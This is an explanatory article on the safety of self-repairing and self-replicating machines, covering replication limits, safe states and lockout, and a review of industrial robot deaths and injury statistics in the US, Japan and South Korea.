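# Safety and control of self-repairing and self-replicating machines for dangerous or repetitive work

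## What these machines are and what can go wrong

Self-repair means that a machine restores its own function after damage, by replacing parts, rearranging them or changing how it moves. Self-replication means that a machine, or a group of machines, builds a working copy of itself that can also replicate. Engineers have proposed both mainly for places where human labour is dangerous or expensive, such as the Moon. The idea of a self-copying machine predates factory robots, and the mathematician John von Neumann described its logic in lectures in the late 1940s. Millions of ordinary robots now work in factories, but robots that cope with their own damage are mostly laboratory machines, and nobody has built a machine that makes a full copy of itself from raw materials.

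### The work and the machines

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually an arm, that moves parts or tools under its own power. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) describes these robots in its technical manual as substitutes for workers in dangerous or repetitive tasks. These tasks include handling hot metal, radioactive material and toxic chemicals, lifting heavy loads, and making the same movement all day.

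Roboticists usually call dangerous or repetitive work "dull, dirty and dangerous", though they seldom explain what they mean by it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues, 2026) examined 919 robotics papers that used the phrase and found that 25 defined any part of it and 80 named an actual job. It defines dangerous work as work that results in injury or the risk of harm, a definition taken from occupational safety statistics. Dull work includes loading dozens of identical parts onto a conveyor (Owen-Hill, *Five Highly Dangerous Jobs That Robots Can Do Safely*). Dirty work includes clearing up after farm animals, the subject of a case study from the European Union's workplace-safety agency (EU-OSHA, *A robot automating manure cleaning to maintain hygiene in livestock*). *Robotics in the Workplace*, an overview from the US government's occupational-safety research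 institute, NIOSH, lists inspecting offshore oil rigs and spraying pesticide among hazardous jobs.

The machines differ in how close people get to them. A fixed arm normally stands inside a cage, and nobody should be within its reach while it runs. A collaborative arm shares its space with a worker, so it needs other protections. It may slow or stop as someone approaches, move only when the worker guides it by hand, or limit its force so that contact causes no injury. A mobile robot finds its own way around a building, sometimes with an arm mounted on top, so its hazards move with it. A person controls a remotely operated machine from somewhere else. The term "collaborative" describes the whole installation, and a small arm is not necessarily safe. OSHA warns that even a robot with a payload of 3 kilograms can have very dangerous uses. For example, a light arm holding a blade could cut someone.

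### From repair by people to self-replication

The ordinary factory arm is at the bottom of the scale. When a motor or cable fails, the arm stops and a technician goes in to replace the part. A machine one step up adapts to damage without repairing it. For example, a six-legged robot with a broken leg tries other gaits until it finds one that works on five legs, so it can walk back to the workshop.

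The next kind of machine swaps its own parts. Factories have had a limited version of this for decades. Freitas and Zachary (1981) described an Ingersoll-Rand plant in which six machine tools, controlled by a central computer, drew on about 200 cutting and drilling tools in automatic changers. Changing a drill bit is much simpler than changing a failed motor, but in both cases the machine removes one component and fits another without a person reaching inside.

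A machine at the next level up assembles a copy of itself from parts somebody supplies. In *Robotic Budding*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built robots from identical modules, each with its own battery, controller, two motors and a set of magnets. A person steered a five-module robot to five spare modules, one after another. The spares latched on, folded into a second body and broke away as a separate robot, which the operator then drove through a few turns. A three-module version did the same. The team reports one success with each body shape and has not yet tested whether a copy can make another copy.

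That missing test matters because a machine has not fully replicated itself unless its copy can also make copies. A 1980 NASA summer study called it the Fertility Test. The study's chapter *Feasibility*, published in 1982, set out four phases of development. In the first phase the machine works from ready-made parts, and it must pass the test to complete that phase. In the second it also assembles other useful objects. In the third it receives only metal bars, ingots and sheets, and in the fourth only ores and soil.

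No machine has reached the top of the scale, which is making copies of itself from raw materials. Factories where robots help build robots still depend on people and purchased parts. The NASA team designed a self-copying factory on paper. A 100-ton "seed" would land on the Moon, dig and refine the soil, and produce its own weight in new machinery every year. The team called its figures crude estimates.

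The distinction between repair and replication on this scale bears directly on safety. *Feasibility* defines repair as work a machine does on itself that leaves the number of machines, their designed mass and their complexity unchanged, whereas replication changes the number.

### Closure and vitamin parts

Closure is the share of the parts, materials, energy and information needed to copy a machine that the machine can supply itself. If a machine has 100 parts and can make 95 of them, its closure counted by parts is 95 percent, but someone must supply the other five for every copy. A component or material that a replicating machine needs but cannot make is called a vitamin part, and whoever supplies it can stop replication by withholding it. The NASA team expected vitamin parts to include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

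If the five missing parts are microchips, they may weigh almost nothing, so the factory could have 99.9 percent closure by weight and still depend just as much on outside supply. Even a factory that makes all its components lacks closure of information if it is run from a control room on Earth.

A machine that can make 95 of its 100 parts may need to make more than the remaining five to reach full closure. According to *Are self replicating machines feasible*, full closure also includes all the tools for making the parts, and each new tool has parts of its own. Suppose that making each missing part requires, on average, half an additional part that the machine also cannot make. The list of missing parts then grows from 5 to 7.5 to 8.75 and levels off at 10. If the average is one or more, the list never stops growing.

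Raw materials pose a similar problem. *Feasibility* estimated that going from about 90 percent to complete closure would require processing 10 to 1,000 times as much soil, and concluded that importing the remainder from Earth might well be cheaper. The machines may therefore continue to depend on an outside supplier for economic reasons, even if nobody plans this as a safety measure. How much protection this gives depends on the part, and dependence on a cheap chip that anyone can buy gives very little.

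### Stopping a machine safely

Most protections around robots keep people and moving machinery apart. A guard is a fence or other barrier, and an interlock stops the machine when somebody opens a gate or guard. Light curtains, pressure mats and laser scanners stop it when they detect a person stepping in. An emergency stop is a control, usually a large button, that halts the machine at once. A programmer who has to work inside the fence holds a three-position switch. The robot moves only while the switch is in the middle position, at no more than 250 millimetres a second, and stops if the programmer lets go or clenches the switch in fright.

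Someone who is going to repair the machine also needs lockout, which means cutting the machine's power and locking the switch before anyone enters its reach. Under the US regulation, OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, push buttons do not count as isolating a machine from its energy, so workers cannot rely on the emergency stop. In the sample routine in OSHA's *Typical Minimal Lockout Procedure*, the worker warns colleagues, shuts the machine down, isolates and locks each energy source, and releases or blocks any energy left in springs, capacitors and raised parts. The worker then presses the machine's start button to check that it doesn't start. This routine would have prevented an accident described in OSHA's manual, in which a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch while a maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot, and the arm struck the worker's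 hand.

A safe state is the condition a machine should enter when something fails. This often, but not always, means standing still without power. A US machine-tool standard, quoted in guidance from the state regulator Oregon OSHA, calls for controls that can bring the machine to a safe state even when the safety functions themselves fail.

Switching a machine off can add to the danger. If a hydraulic arm loses pressure while holding a load, it can drop on someone underneath. A mobile robot that loses power in a doorway may block the only exit from a burning room. If a robot stops while pumping coolant, it leaves a growing hazard behind. For this reason, the lockout regulation requires an orderly shutdown. Some safe states keep the power on. In a monitored stop, a collaborative robot's motors stay live while the control system checks that the arm holds still.

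The right safe state therefore depends on the task. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces the rules of a televised robot-fighting contest, under which a machine must cut power to its drive and weapons within one second of losing its radio signal. This rule is sensible in an arena, but it would make a drone flying above a crowd fall onto the people below.

### Four kinds of failure

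Failure containment means keeping a fault in one machine from harming people or spreading to other machines.

The most familiar failure is injury to a person nearby. The robot may hit someone, pin them against a post or throw a part at them. NIOSH counted 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States between 1992 and 2017. OSHA cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many accidents happened outside normal operation, while people were installing, programming, testing or repairing the robot. If a robot could repair itself, fewer people would presumably need to enter its cage, but it might also start moving again when someone thought it was out of action. In a similar accident with an ordinary robot, a service worker cleaned a dirty sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The sensor began working again, and the robot resumed its programmed path and struck the worker.

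A machine can also get lost or stuck where nobody can reach it. The radiation that makes it sensible to send a robot into a cell also keeps people from going in to fetch it, and a broken-down robot may block the way for the next one. Freitas and Zachary saw the same problem with an automated factory on the Moon, which spares workers the danger only until it wears out and a construction crew has to go and overhaul or replace it. They proposed a factory that builds its own successor. Losing a machine this way may injure nobody at first, but it can defeat the purpose of using a robot.

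Repairs and updates cause trouble that is harder to see, because a safety check covers only the machine as it was that day. A heavier replacement gripper, for example, can increase an arm's stopping distance, leaving the existing fence too close. OSHA tells employers to review the risk assessment after any change to the robot's application. It also calls for separate assessments of identical robots in the same plant, since one may stand beside a wall and another beside a walkway. A person who changes an ordinary robot can ask for a new check, but a machine that repairs or reprograms itself may do so with nobody present. Inspectors can quickly compare a checksum, a short number computed from the safety settings, with the value from the last inspection. This would catch an altered speed limit but miss a bent arm for which the robot had learned to compensate.

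Only machines that copy themselves can multiply beyond what anyone intended, and for physical machines this risk exists so far only in calculations. The lunar seed factory in *Feasibility* would double every year after a year of setting up, reaching 512 factories by its tenth working year. Engineers have proposed several ways to limit such growth. Under broadcast control, machines don't store full building instructions and can copy themselves only while an outside transmitter sends those instructions. Freitas and Merkle attribute the design's safety to being able to physically separate the machine from something it needs. Withholding a vitamin part, which the machine needs but can't make, works on the same principle.

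A replication counter is a built-in limit on how many times a machine or its descendants may copy themselves. To cap the total number of machines, something must limit the number of generations as well as the number of copies each machine makes. In one of the NASA layouts, each factory builds three copies and then switches to making other goods, which gives 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories after three generations. If the only limit were three copies per machine, the 27 youngest factories could build 81 more.

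A common defect, meaning one design or software fault present in every copy, can make any of these failures worse because many machines can fail in the same way. Fencing off one robot does little to help, since the others already have the fault. Fleets of identical robots running the same software face this problem today, even though they do not replicate. In a self-copying machine, the defect could also be in the replication counter, and every copy would then inherit both the ability to copy itself and the broken limit.

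## Investigations of deaths caused by industrial robots

Many accidents with industrial robots follow the same sequence. A small fault makes a machine stop or malfunction, someone goes in to deal with it while the power is on, and the machine suddenly starts working again. Fujimori (藤森) describes this as a common pattern in *産業用ロボットの特別規制について*, a report for Japan's labour ministry on the country's robot rules. Of the six main cases below, which are documented in court rulings and accident investigations, three fit the pattern closely. In two others the machine had never stopped, and in the remaining one the victim had asked for the restart.

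### Machines that were still running

Robert Williams, 25, worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. The plant kept its castings in a five-storey automated store, where one-ton carts with mechanical arms shelved and retrieved them. In January 1979 Williams climbed into the racks, and one of these machines struck him from behind and killed him.

Accounts differ on why he went in. The Michigan Court of Appeals, in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), wrote that he had entered the third level to investigate a malfunction. *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983), an Associated Press report of the trial printed in The Michigan Daily, cites testimony that he went in to fetch parts by hand because the system appeared to be miscounting the parts on its shelves. Accounts also give the date as either 25 or 26 January. In both explanations, the storage system had a fault but was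 still running, so the accident did not require a restart.

Litton Systems, the manufacturer, alleged that Ford had agreed to train its employees and to keep them out of the store unless the lockout system was on, but had let Williams in untrained with the system off. The family claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. A jury awarded the family $10 million in 1983, and Litton settled for less without admitting negligence. Litton then tried to recover the money from Ford. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989) because Ford had never expressly agreed to cover such damages. The ruling did not settle whether the lockout system had been off. Neither court made safety recommendations, since they were deciding who should pay.

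Popular accounts add that the robot kept working. Posch (2026) writes in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* that half an hour passed before anyone discovered the body, and a headline in the International Business Times UK, *A One-Ton Ford Robot Crushed a Man then Kept Working Over Him*, gives the same figure. This is plausible for a machine that nobody had switched off, but the two court opinions and the 1983 trial report don't mention it.

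The robot was also running in the first such death NIOSH investigated, at a Michigan die-casting company in July 1984. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, call it the first publicly documented robot death in the United States, although newspapers had covered the Williams trial a year before. The victim was 34, had 15 years' experience in die casting and had just taken the manufacturer's one-week robot course. His robot removed castings from a machine, dipped them in a tank and placed them in a press, a 27-step routine that took about a minute.

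Two horizontal rails with an interlocked gate protected the cell but left gaps of about 81 and 48 centimetres at the ends. The man either climbed the rails or walked through a gap. He had an air hose with him, so colleagues thought he had gone in to blow scrap metal off the floor. The back of the robot swung round and pinned him against a steel post meant to restrain the arm if it moved erratically. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest. A worker at the next machine went to look after hearing the hose hiss steadily for 10 to 15 minutes. Colleagues tried several times to move the robot away with its handheld programming control before a manager succeeded with one from another robot. The man died five days later.

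Sanderson and colleagues suggest that the victim's own behaviour may have been the major factor, because his trainers and fellow workers had warned him not to enter. Their description of the cell gives at least as much reason to blame its design. The interlocked gate stood beside an opening wide enough to walk through, so people could enter without triggering the interlock. The safety post created the pinch point that killed him, and neither he nor the management had recognised the danger. The investigators recommended a complete fence with interlocked gates, no more safety posts, and marking the robot's full reach on the floor. They also suggested software that reverses the robot when it meets an obstruction. The company replaced the rails with a chain-link fence that closed the gaps.

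### Machines that were waiting

Kenji Urada died at a Kawasaki plant in Japan in 1981, and writers often say he had jumped a safety fence to repair a robot. In Posch's account, he climbed over the fence because opening it would have cut the power, then accidentally activated the robot's arm. Fujimori instead writes that Urada was inspecting and servicing faulty equipment beside the robot when its arm pressed into his back and ruptured his internal organs. *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports an International Labour Organization summary of a 1981 Japanese accident that also describes a mechanic being crushed between a robot and a processing machine.

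*Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA*, by Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues (1982) at the Japanese labour ministry's safety institute, describes a very similar accident without naming the victim. A worker found a fault in a shaving machine, which finishes metal parts and ran in step with a robot. He switched off the link between the two machines, adjusted the shaving machine by hand and switched the link back on. The robot, which had been waiting behind him, extended its arm and crushed him against the machine. If this was Urada, he restarted the robot himself by finishing the repair, and he lacked a lockout on the robot, which was not the machine he was fixing.

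Sanderson and colleagues list four Japanese deaths. In one, a repairman climbed a safety fence before a robot pushed him into a grinding machine. In another, a man reactivated a robot while he was still standing between it and a planer. These could be separate accidents, or two versions of the same accident that reached English readers by different routes.

Kawaguchi and colleagues explain that a motionless robot can be dangerous because, in automatic mode, it often stands still until some condition is met, such as a signal from the next machine or the arrival of a part. It is still working, its power is on, and other equipment will send the command to move. In another of their cases, a man noticed a defective part on a conveyor while the robot was still. He climbed up and lifted the part with both hands, which apparently tripped a limit switch (a small switch that detects position) and probably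 gave the robot its signal to continue. The arm started and pinned him from behind.

An emergency stop would have helped in such cases, but Kawaguchi and colleagues observe that people are more reluctant to use it on larger production lines because it halts everything. They called for more reliable emergency stops, fewer tasks within the robot's reach and robots that detect a person approaching. They did not want workers to be solely responsible for avoiding accidents.

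A driverless forklift killed a man in much the same way in Washington State in December 2015. It navigated a water-bottling plant using lasers and reflectors. When its sensors detected an obstacle, it stopped, sounded an alarm, and moved on automatically once the obstacle was gone. The manufacturer therefore told users to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle.

Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues describe the death of a 45-year-old dock coordinator in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*. He heard the alarm and apparently went to remove a piece of plastic stuck to the vehicle's raised forks. He had not pressed the emergency stop, and was probably bending or kneeling where the sensors could not detect him. When the plastic came loose, the forks came down and crushed him against the vehicle. A sticker on the machine warned people to stay clear of the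 forks, according to Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication.

The state's investigators recommended putting the manufacturer's safety requirements into written procedures, training workers in the specific hazards and making spot checks. These measures all depend on the worker remembering to press the button. A forklift that stayed still until someone deliberately restarted it would also protect a worker who forgot, but it would block the aisle until then. After the accident, the plant bought long-handled cutting tools so that workers could remove plastic without reaching under the forks, which protects them even if the forklift restarts.

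### Restarts that people ordered

Sometimes the person operating a robot doesn't know that someone is in its work area. On 21 September 2026, a palletising robot, which stacks goods on pallets, developed a fault during a test at a food plant in Goseong, South Korea. Staff stopped it, dealt with the problem and told workers to leave the area. Seol (설, 2026) reports in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* that they then restarted it without noticing a contractor's employee, a man in his forties, who was still tidying products on a pallet. The robot crushed his upper body, and he died four days later. The labour ministry ordered work at the site to stop. A week after the accident, the ministry and the police were still investigating which safeguards had failed.

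Operators need to check that everyone has left a robot's work area before restarting it, because people may still be inside after being told to leave. Kawaguchi and colleagues described an old case in which an operator in a welding shop pressed the start button without checking for a man who had stepped inside to explain the robot to two coworkers. The arm crushed the man against a frame. If everyone who enters puts a personal padlock on the power switch, nobody can restart the machine until the last person comes out and removes theirs.

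The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces an official summary of a fatal US accident in March 2018. A 63-year-old employee entered a cell with three robots to adjust a sensor, then told the operator to start the equipment to check the adjustment. The employee watched two complete cycles without trouble but stepped into one robot's area during the third. The robot came down on the employee's head and pushed it onto a jig, a frame that holds parts in place, where a probe pierced the skull.

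The summary contains no recommendations and does not describe the cell's safeguards. Locking out the power during the adjustment would not have been enough, because the employee died while checking the result. The programmer's three-position switch is meant for this kind of work, but it keeps the robot slow. Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that slow movements don't show whether a robot will work properly at normal speed, so people move in close to watch it run. A camera or a window in the guard would let them watch from outside.

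### Testing the pattern

Sato, in *Safety Assessment of Automated Production Systems Using Microelectronics*, a 1985 study from the same Japanese institute, set out the logic of these accidents as a fault tree. This is a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of events that can cause it. One branch covers a worker who deals with a fault while the robot is in automatic operation. Assuming no barrier protects the worker, four things are needed for the arm to hit them:

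- the worker is within the robot's reach
- the robot receives an intended command to move
- no working interlock stops it
- the power is on

The accident in this branch cannot happen if any one of these is missing. The command can be an ordinary one, such as the signal that ends a wait, so the robot doesn't have to malfunction. Sato also lists mistaking a waiting robot for a fully stopped one as one of the reasons people enter. The model helps explain why the 1979 and 1984 deaths resemble the others even though nothing restarted, since a program that is already running can supply the command just as a restart can.

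Other branches cover unintended commands. Schoonover and colleagues describe an operator who was moving the power cable of a remote-controlled demolition robot when he bumped the controller on his waist against the machine. The robot, which was not in emergency-stop mode, moved and pinned him against a wall. He survived with crush injuries.

Wanda Holbrook's death at a car-parts plant in Michigan in July 2015 only partly fits the pattern. She was inspecting equipment that wasn't working properly, according to Khoury, in *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker*. But the complaint quoted by Beasley Allen, a law firm, alleges that a robot entered her section from the neighbouring one, tried to load a part into a fixture that already held one, and crushed her head. Her widower also alleged that safety doors meant to prevent such movement had not worked, as Courthouse News reported.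 These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. If they are right, cutting the power to the equipment she was inspecting would not have saved her unless it also stopped the robot from the neighbouring section.

Some robots do malfunction. In a 1987 Los Angeles Times report, *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots*, a Japanese Labour Ministry official attributed six of ten deaths to unexpected movements, such as turning left instead of right. One man was repairing a robot's arm when it shot upward and hit him. Kawaguchi and colleagues mention a car factory where an arm rose suddenly when somebody switched off the hydraulic supply, so cutting the power can itself cause movement.

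These deaths more consistently involve a person being trapped against something solid than a robot restarting. Sanderson and colleagues noticed this in the 1984 case and the four Japanese ones, and the same thing happened with the forklift's body, the jig and Holbrook's fixture. Even a slow arm can kill someone who has no room to move away, particularly if it comes from behind. Japanese guidance on robots that share space with people, summarised by Fujimori, therefore covers whether there is at least 500 millimetres between the arm and nearby structures, and whether a trapped person can be freed by hand without using the robot's motors. Being able to free the person by hand would have mattered in 1984, when the rescuers had to find a second control.

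### The limits of individual cases

Investigations that explain how individual deaths happened cannot show how often such deaths occur. Claims Journal found only three robot deaths in the database of detailed investigations that includes the forklift report, far fewer than the 41 in NIOSH's count. One was the 1984 death. Another, from 2001, involved a worker who put his head beneath a robot to look inside a moulding machine. Cases that investigators choose to examine, or that families take to court, may not be typical. The part of the pattern that concerns entry has broader support. *Proposal of Revision of Regulations Based on Labour Accident Analysis* (Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues, 2012) found that the most common cause of the Japanese accidents it analysed was people entering a robot's working area for maintenance and inspection.

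Case reports rarely describe cases in which safeguards worked. Kawaguchi and colleagues mention an emergency stop that saved a worker from being crushed, but such near misses seldom lead to an investigation, and nobody investigates when a person finds the gate locked and walks away. We therefore can't use case reports to determine how many deaths fences and interlocks have prevented, or which of them works best.

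These investigations are also weak evidence about motives. The die caster and the forklift victim both died without explaining why they had gone in, so investigators had to infer their reasons from an air hose and a piece of plastic. Attributing such deaths to carelessness is unsatisfactory. In the 1984 case, the man had broken a rule, but the company could also have closed the gaps.

### If the machine could clear its own faults

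In several of these cases, workers would not have needed to enter if the machine had cleared its own jams. The forklift victim would not have needed to touch the plastic, and the man on the conveyor could have left the defective part alone. A storage system that corrected its own parts counts might have kept Williams out of the racks. It is less clear that self-repair would have helped in the other cases. The die caster seems to have gone in to clean the floor around a robot that was working normally. In Goseong, staff had already dealt with the fault and the victim was tidying products, so the robot would have needed to do the tidying too.

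The same ability could also have caused deaths. The forklift already had a simple form of automatic recovery, which killed the man. Suppose it had also carried a tool for removing plastic and made three attempts, a minute apart. A worker arriving between attempts would have seen a stationary vehicle with plastic hanging from its forks, and could not have known whether it had stopped for good or was about to start another attempt.

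A recovery program also has to distinguish a jam from a person. In 1984 the obstruction was the man's chest. Pushing harder would have made matters worse, but the reversing software that Sanderson and colleagues suggested might have released him within seconds.

For a self-repairing machine, the conditions for restarting matter as much as the ability to make the repair. The machine could restart automatically only when sensors confirm that its entire reach is empty, including the space under a raised fork or behind an arm. Otherwise, someone outside would have to restart it and would need a reliable way to know that everyone had left. Lockout would also have to disable the repair functions, which may be difficult with robots like the ones Zhang and colleagues built from magnetic modules, because each module has its own battery and there is no single power switch to lock.

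## How often robots injure workers

Robots rarely kill people at work. Official counts for the United States average about two deaths a year, while lesser injuries lead to about 50 compensation claims a year in Ohio alone. These figures are better evidence of how people get hurt than of how likely they are to get hurt, because none of the counts include how many people work near robots or for how long.

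### Deaths and injuries on record

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) is the source of NIOSH's count of 41 deaths in 26 years. Layne, a NIOSH researcher, used a federal register of fatal work injuries that draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports, investigations and news stories. Because the register had no separate code for robots, Layne searched its short written descriptions for terms such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to check that a robot was involved.

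Stationary robots accounted for 34 of the deaths (83 percent) and mobile robots for seven. According to the descriptions, a robot moving under its own power made direct contact with the victim in 32 cases. The total death count could also include someone who fell while repairing a motionless robot. The number of deaths changed little over time, with seven in the first six years and then nine, nine, seven and nine in successive five-year periods.

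At least 24 of the 41 people died during robot maintenance. The descriptions specify the task in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of those 17 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Maintenance accounted for 42 percent of deaths in the first half of the period (8 of 19) and 73 percent in the second (16 of 22).

That rise may come from better records. From 2011 the register allowed much longer descriptions, and these gave the type of robot more often, in 20 of the 22 later deaths compared with 10 of the 19 earlier ones. Layne therefore treats the maintenance figures as minimums. If the true share among the earlier deaths was also 73 percent, about 30 of the 41 deaths involved maintenance. The rise may also be due to chance, because the numbers are small. If the true share never changed, a gap at least this wide would appear about 6 percent of the time.

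US employers must also report severe injuries that people survive. According to AIHA's *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026), these reports cover hospital stays, amputations and the loss of an eye, and the federal rules apply to about half of US workers. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents in the reports for 2015 to 2022, or about ten a year. Employers filed 9,034 severe injury reports of all kinds in 2024, so robots probably account for roughly one report in a thousand.

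Fixed robots caused 54 of the 77 accidents, mostly amputating fingers or fracturing the head or torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly breaking legs and feet. They caused 30 percent of these accidents but only 17 percent of the deaths Layne counted. Mobile robots may have become more common by the later period, or their accidents may be less often fatal than those involving fixed robots.

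Most injuries are much less serious. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched the claims held by Ohio's state insurer, which covers about two-thirds of the state's workers, and found 2,399 that matched their keywords. After three reviewers read each one separately, the team confirmed that 1,076 involved a robot. In 85 percent of these, the worker missed no more than seven days of work. The remaining 159 claims accounted for 91 percent of the $8.3 million total cost, and about half of the total went to six people who could never work again.

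Many of these workers were not hit by a moving robot. Contact with objects or equipment, which includes bumping into things, caused 58 percent of the claims. Strains and other overexertion, for example from lifting robot parts or loading a machine, caused 21 percent, and falls, slips and trips caused 11 percent. The robot had no power in at least 202 cases. Suresh and colleagues classify 76 percent of the claims as collaborative, but that category covers applications such as assembly, material handling and welding, so robots designed to work beside people did not necessarily cause all of these injuries.

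Robot-related injury claims in Ohio fell by 51 percent over the 20 years, and those involving eight or more days off work fell by 61 percent. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards and better technology helped. This is plausible, but they could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for every firm. Fewer factory jobs would also reduce the number of claims, and the period ends in 2020, when the pandemic interrupted work. Most very large employers insure themselves, so the data leave out many of the plants most likely to have robots.

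*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, collected from official statistics and investigation reports. Robots trapped or crushed people in 191 of them and collided with people in 134. The study classifies 43 percent of the accidents as happening during maintenance, 46 percent during operation and 11 percent during installation or preparation. The operation group includes accidents in which people removed foreign material without properly stopping the robot, so some of them could also count as maintenance.

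The Korean totals are somewhat uncertain. Lee and colleagues give a range of 27 to 49 accidents a year, but they also cite an earlier investigation that found 273 between 2011 and 2015. That is an average of about 55 a year, higher than even the worst year in their range. They also place the lowest year in 2007, before their study period began. The two investigations may have used different criteria, or one of the counts may be wrong.

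### Why the counts disagree

The four studies used very different thresholds for what counts as an accident:

| Study | Place and period | Type of case | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | United States, 1992–2017 | Death | 41 | 1.6 |
| Sanders and colleagues | US employers under federal rules, 2015–2022 | Hospital stay, amputation or loss of an eye | 77 | 9.6 |
| Suresh and colleagues | Insured employers in Ohio, 2001–2020 | Compensation claim | 1,076 | 54 |
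| Lee and colleagues | South Korea, 2009–2019 | Injury in official accident records | 369 | 34 |

Ohio's yearly average number of claims is more than five times the severe-injury figure for half the US workforce, mainly because claims include injuries as minor as bruises. The totals for these four kinds of case would differ even if searches found every case.

Researchers also lack an agreed definition of a robot. NIOSH describes robots as machines or automated technologies that can perform a series of actions, a definition broad enough that it would include dishwashers. Its examples range from caged robotic arms to drones and powered exoskeletons (wearable frames that support the body). A narrower definition would exclude some of these and lower the count of robot injuries.

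Without standard codes, researchers have to rely on the wording of employers' and officials' reports. A search misses a robot described as a "manipulator" unless it includes that word. Suresh and colleagues included it, but Layne did not, and suspects that the 41 deaths are an undercount. Searches also return irrelevant cases. A search for "robot" in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* returns the case of a worker who died of natural causes, and more than half of the keyword matches in Ohio did not involve robots or were too doubtful to include.

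NIOSH's own figures show how much these choices can matter. In announcing its robotics research centre, NIOSH (2017) said its researchers had identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. Layne's later count is 20 deaths lower, despite covering two more years. ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017), an article in a safety trade magazine, says the 61 deaths came from the same federal register that Layne used, so a change of data source doesn't explain the difference.

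NIOSH does not appear to have explained the change publicly. The 2017 announcement gives no search method, Layne's paper does not mention the earlier figure, and NIOSH's overview of workplace robotics, updated in October 2026, gives only the figure of 41. The most likely explanation is stricter checking. Layne excluded cases in which "robot" appeared only in a description of the victim's usual job, and the earlier team may have kept them. The earlier team may also have used a broader definition or more keywords, in which case some of the 20 deaths missing from the lower figure could be robot-related. The lower figure is the better one to use because its method is published, but the true number could be higher.

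New codes should make it easier to identify deaths and injuries involving robots from 2023 onwards. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which runs the register, has added a code for "autonomous or robotic system failure" and now separates injuries during normal machine operation from those during maintenance or malfunction. Many robot deaths could still go unrecorded under the failure code, because a robot can kill someone while working as programmed.

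### Deaths per robot

A death rate requires an estimate of the number of robots. EHS Today's *OSHA, Trade Group Update Safety Guide for Working with Robots* cites an industry estimate from 2021 of more than 310,000 industrial robots in US factories. Combining this with Layne's count gives:

- 41 deaths ÷ 26 years = 1.58 deaths a year
- 1.58 ÷ 310,000 × 100,000 = about 0.5 deaths a year per 100,000 robots

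This rate is probably too low. The estimate of 310,000 robots dates from after the deaths occurred, and factories had fewer robots in the 1990s. If the average over those 26 years was half that number, the rate doubles to about 1.0. Also using the earlier count of 61 deaths in 24 years raises it to 1.6. However, including the seven deaths involving mobile robots could make the rate too high, since an estimate of industrial robots in factories may not include driverless forklifts. Removing those deaths and keeping the original 310,000 gives 0.4. The calculation therefore suggests a rate near one death a year per 100,000 robots, but it is too rough to compare one year or country with another.

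It also can't be compared with the usual death rate per 100,000 workers, because several people may work around one robot while another runs all night with nobody nearby. A rate per hour spent within reach of a robot would be more useful, particularly for maintenance, which probably takes little of the time but accounts for more than half of the deaths.

According to Layne, annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 between 1993 and 2017, while US deaths stayed roughly level. If the number of robots in the United States also grew strongly, deaths per robot probably fell. In 2017 NIOSH expected deaths to rise as companies installed more robots and began using new types. In slides from 2023, NIOSH instead described traditional robots as having a good safety record, citing the 41 deaths. That may be true of caged arms, but a low total could also mean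 that few people go near them.

### Do robots make work safer overall?

Injury counts do not include people who avoided an injury because a robot lifted the load or handled the hot metal. Economists try to measure this benefit by checking whether places or industries that use more robots have fewer injuries overall.

*Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2020), the main US study, used injury records from individual workplaces. The team found that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots reduced work-related injuries by about 16 percent overall and by 28 percent in manufacturing. They found no effect in sectors with less exposure to robots, which makes the result more convincing, because a general improvement in local safety should have reduced injuries in those sectors too.

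In a later version of the study, Gihleb and colleagues compared commuting zones (areas where people both live and work) and estimated that robots reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 workers. EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* reports that this estimate is for an increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers, and that injuries in manufacturing fell by 1.75 per 100 workers.

If the reduction of 1.2 injuries per 100 workers (12 per 1,000) applied to everyone in the area, each additional robot would be associated with about nine fewer injuries a year (12 ÷ 1.34). One welding arm seems unlikely to prevent that many by itself. The workplaces in the data may be more dangerous than average, or companies may replace old machinery and reorganise work when they buy robots. Some dangerous jobs may also disappear. The study is good evidence that injuries fall where robots spread,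 but weaker evidence of how many injuries each robot prevents.

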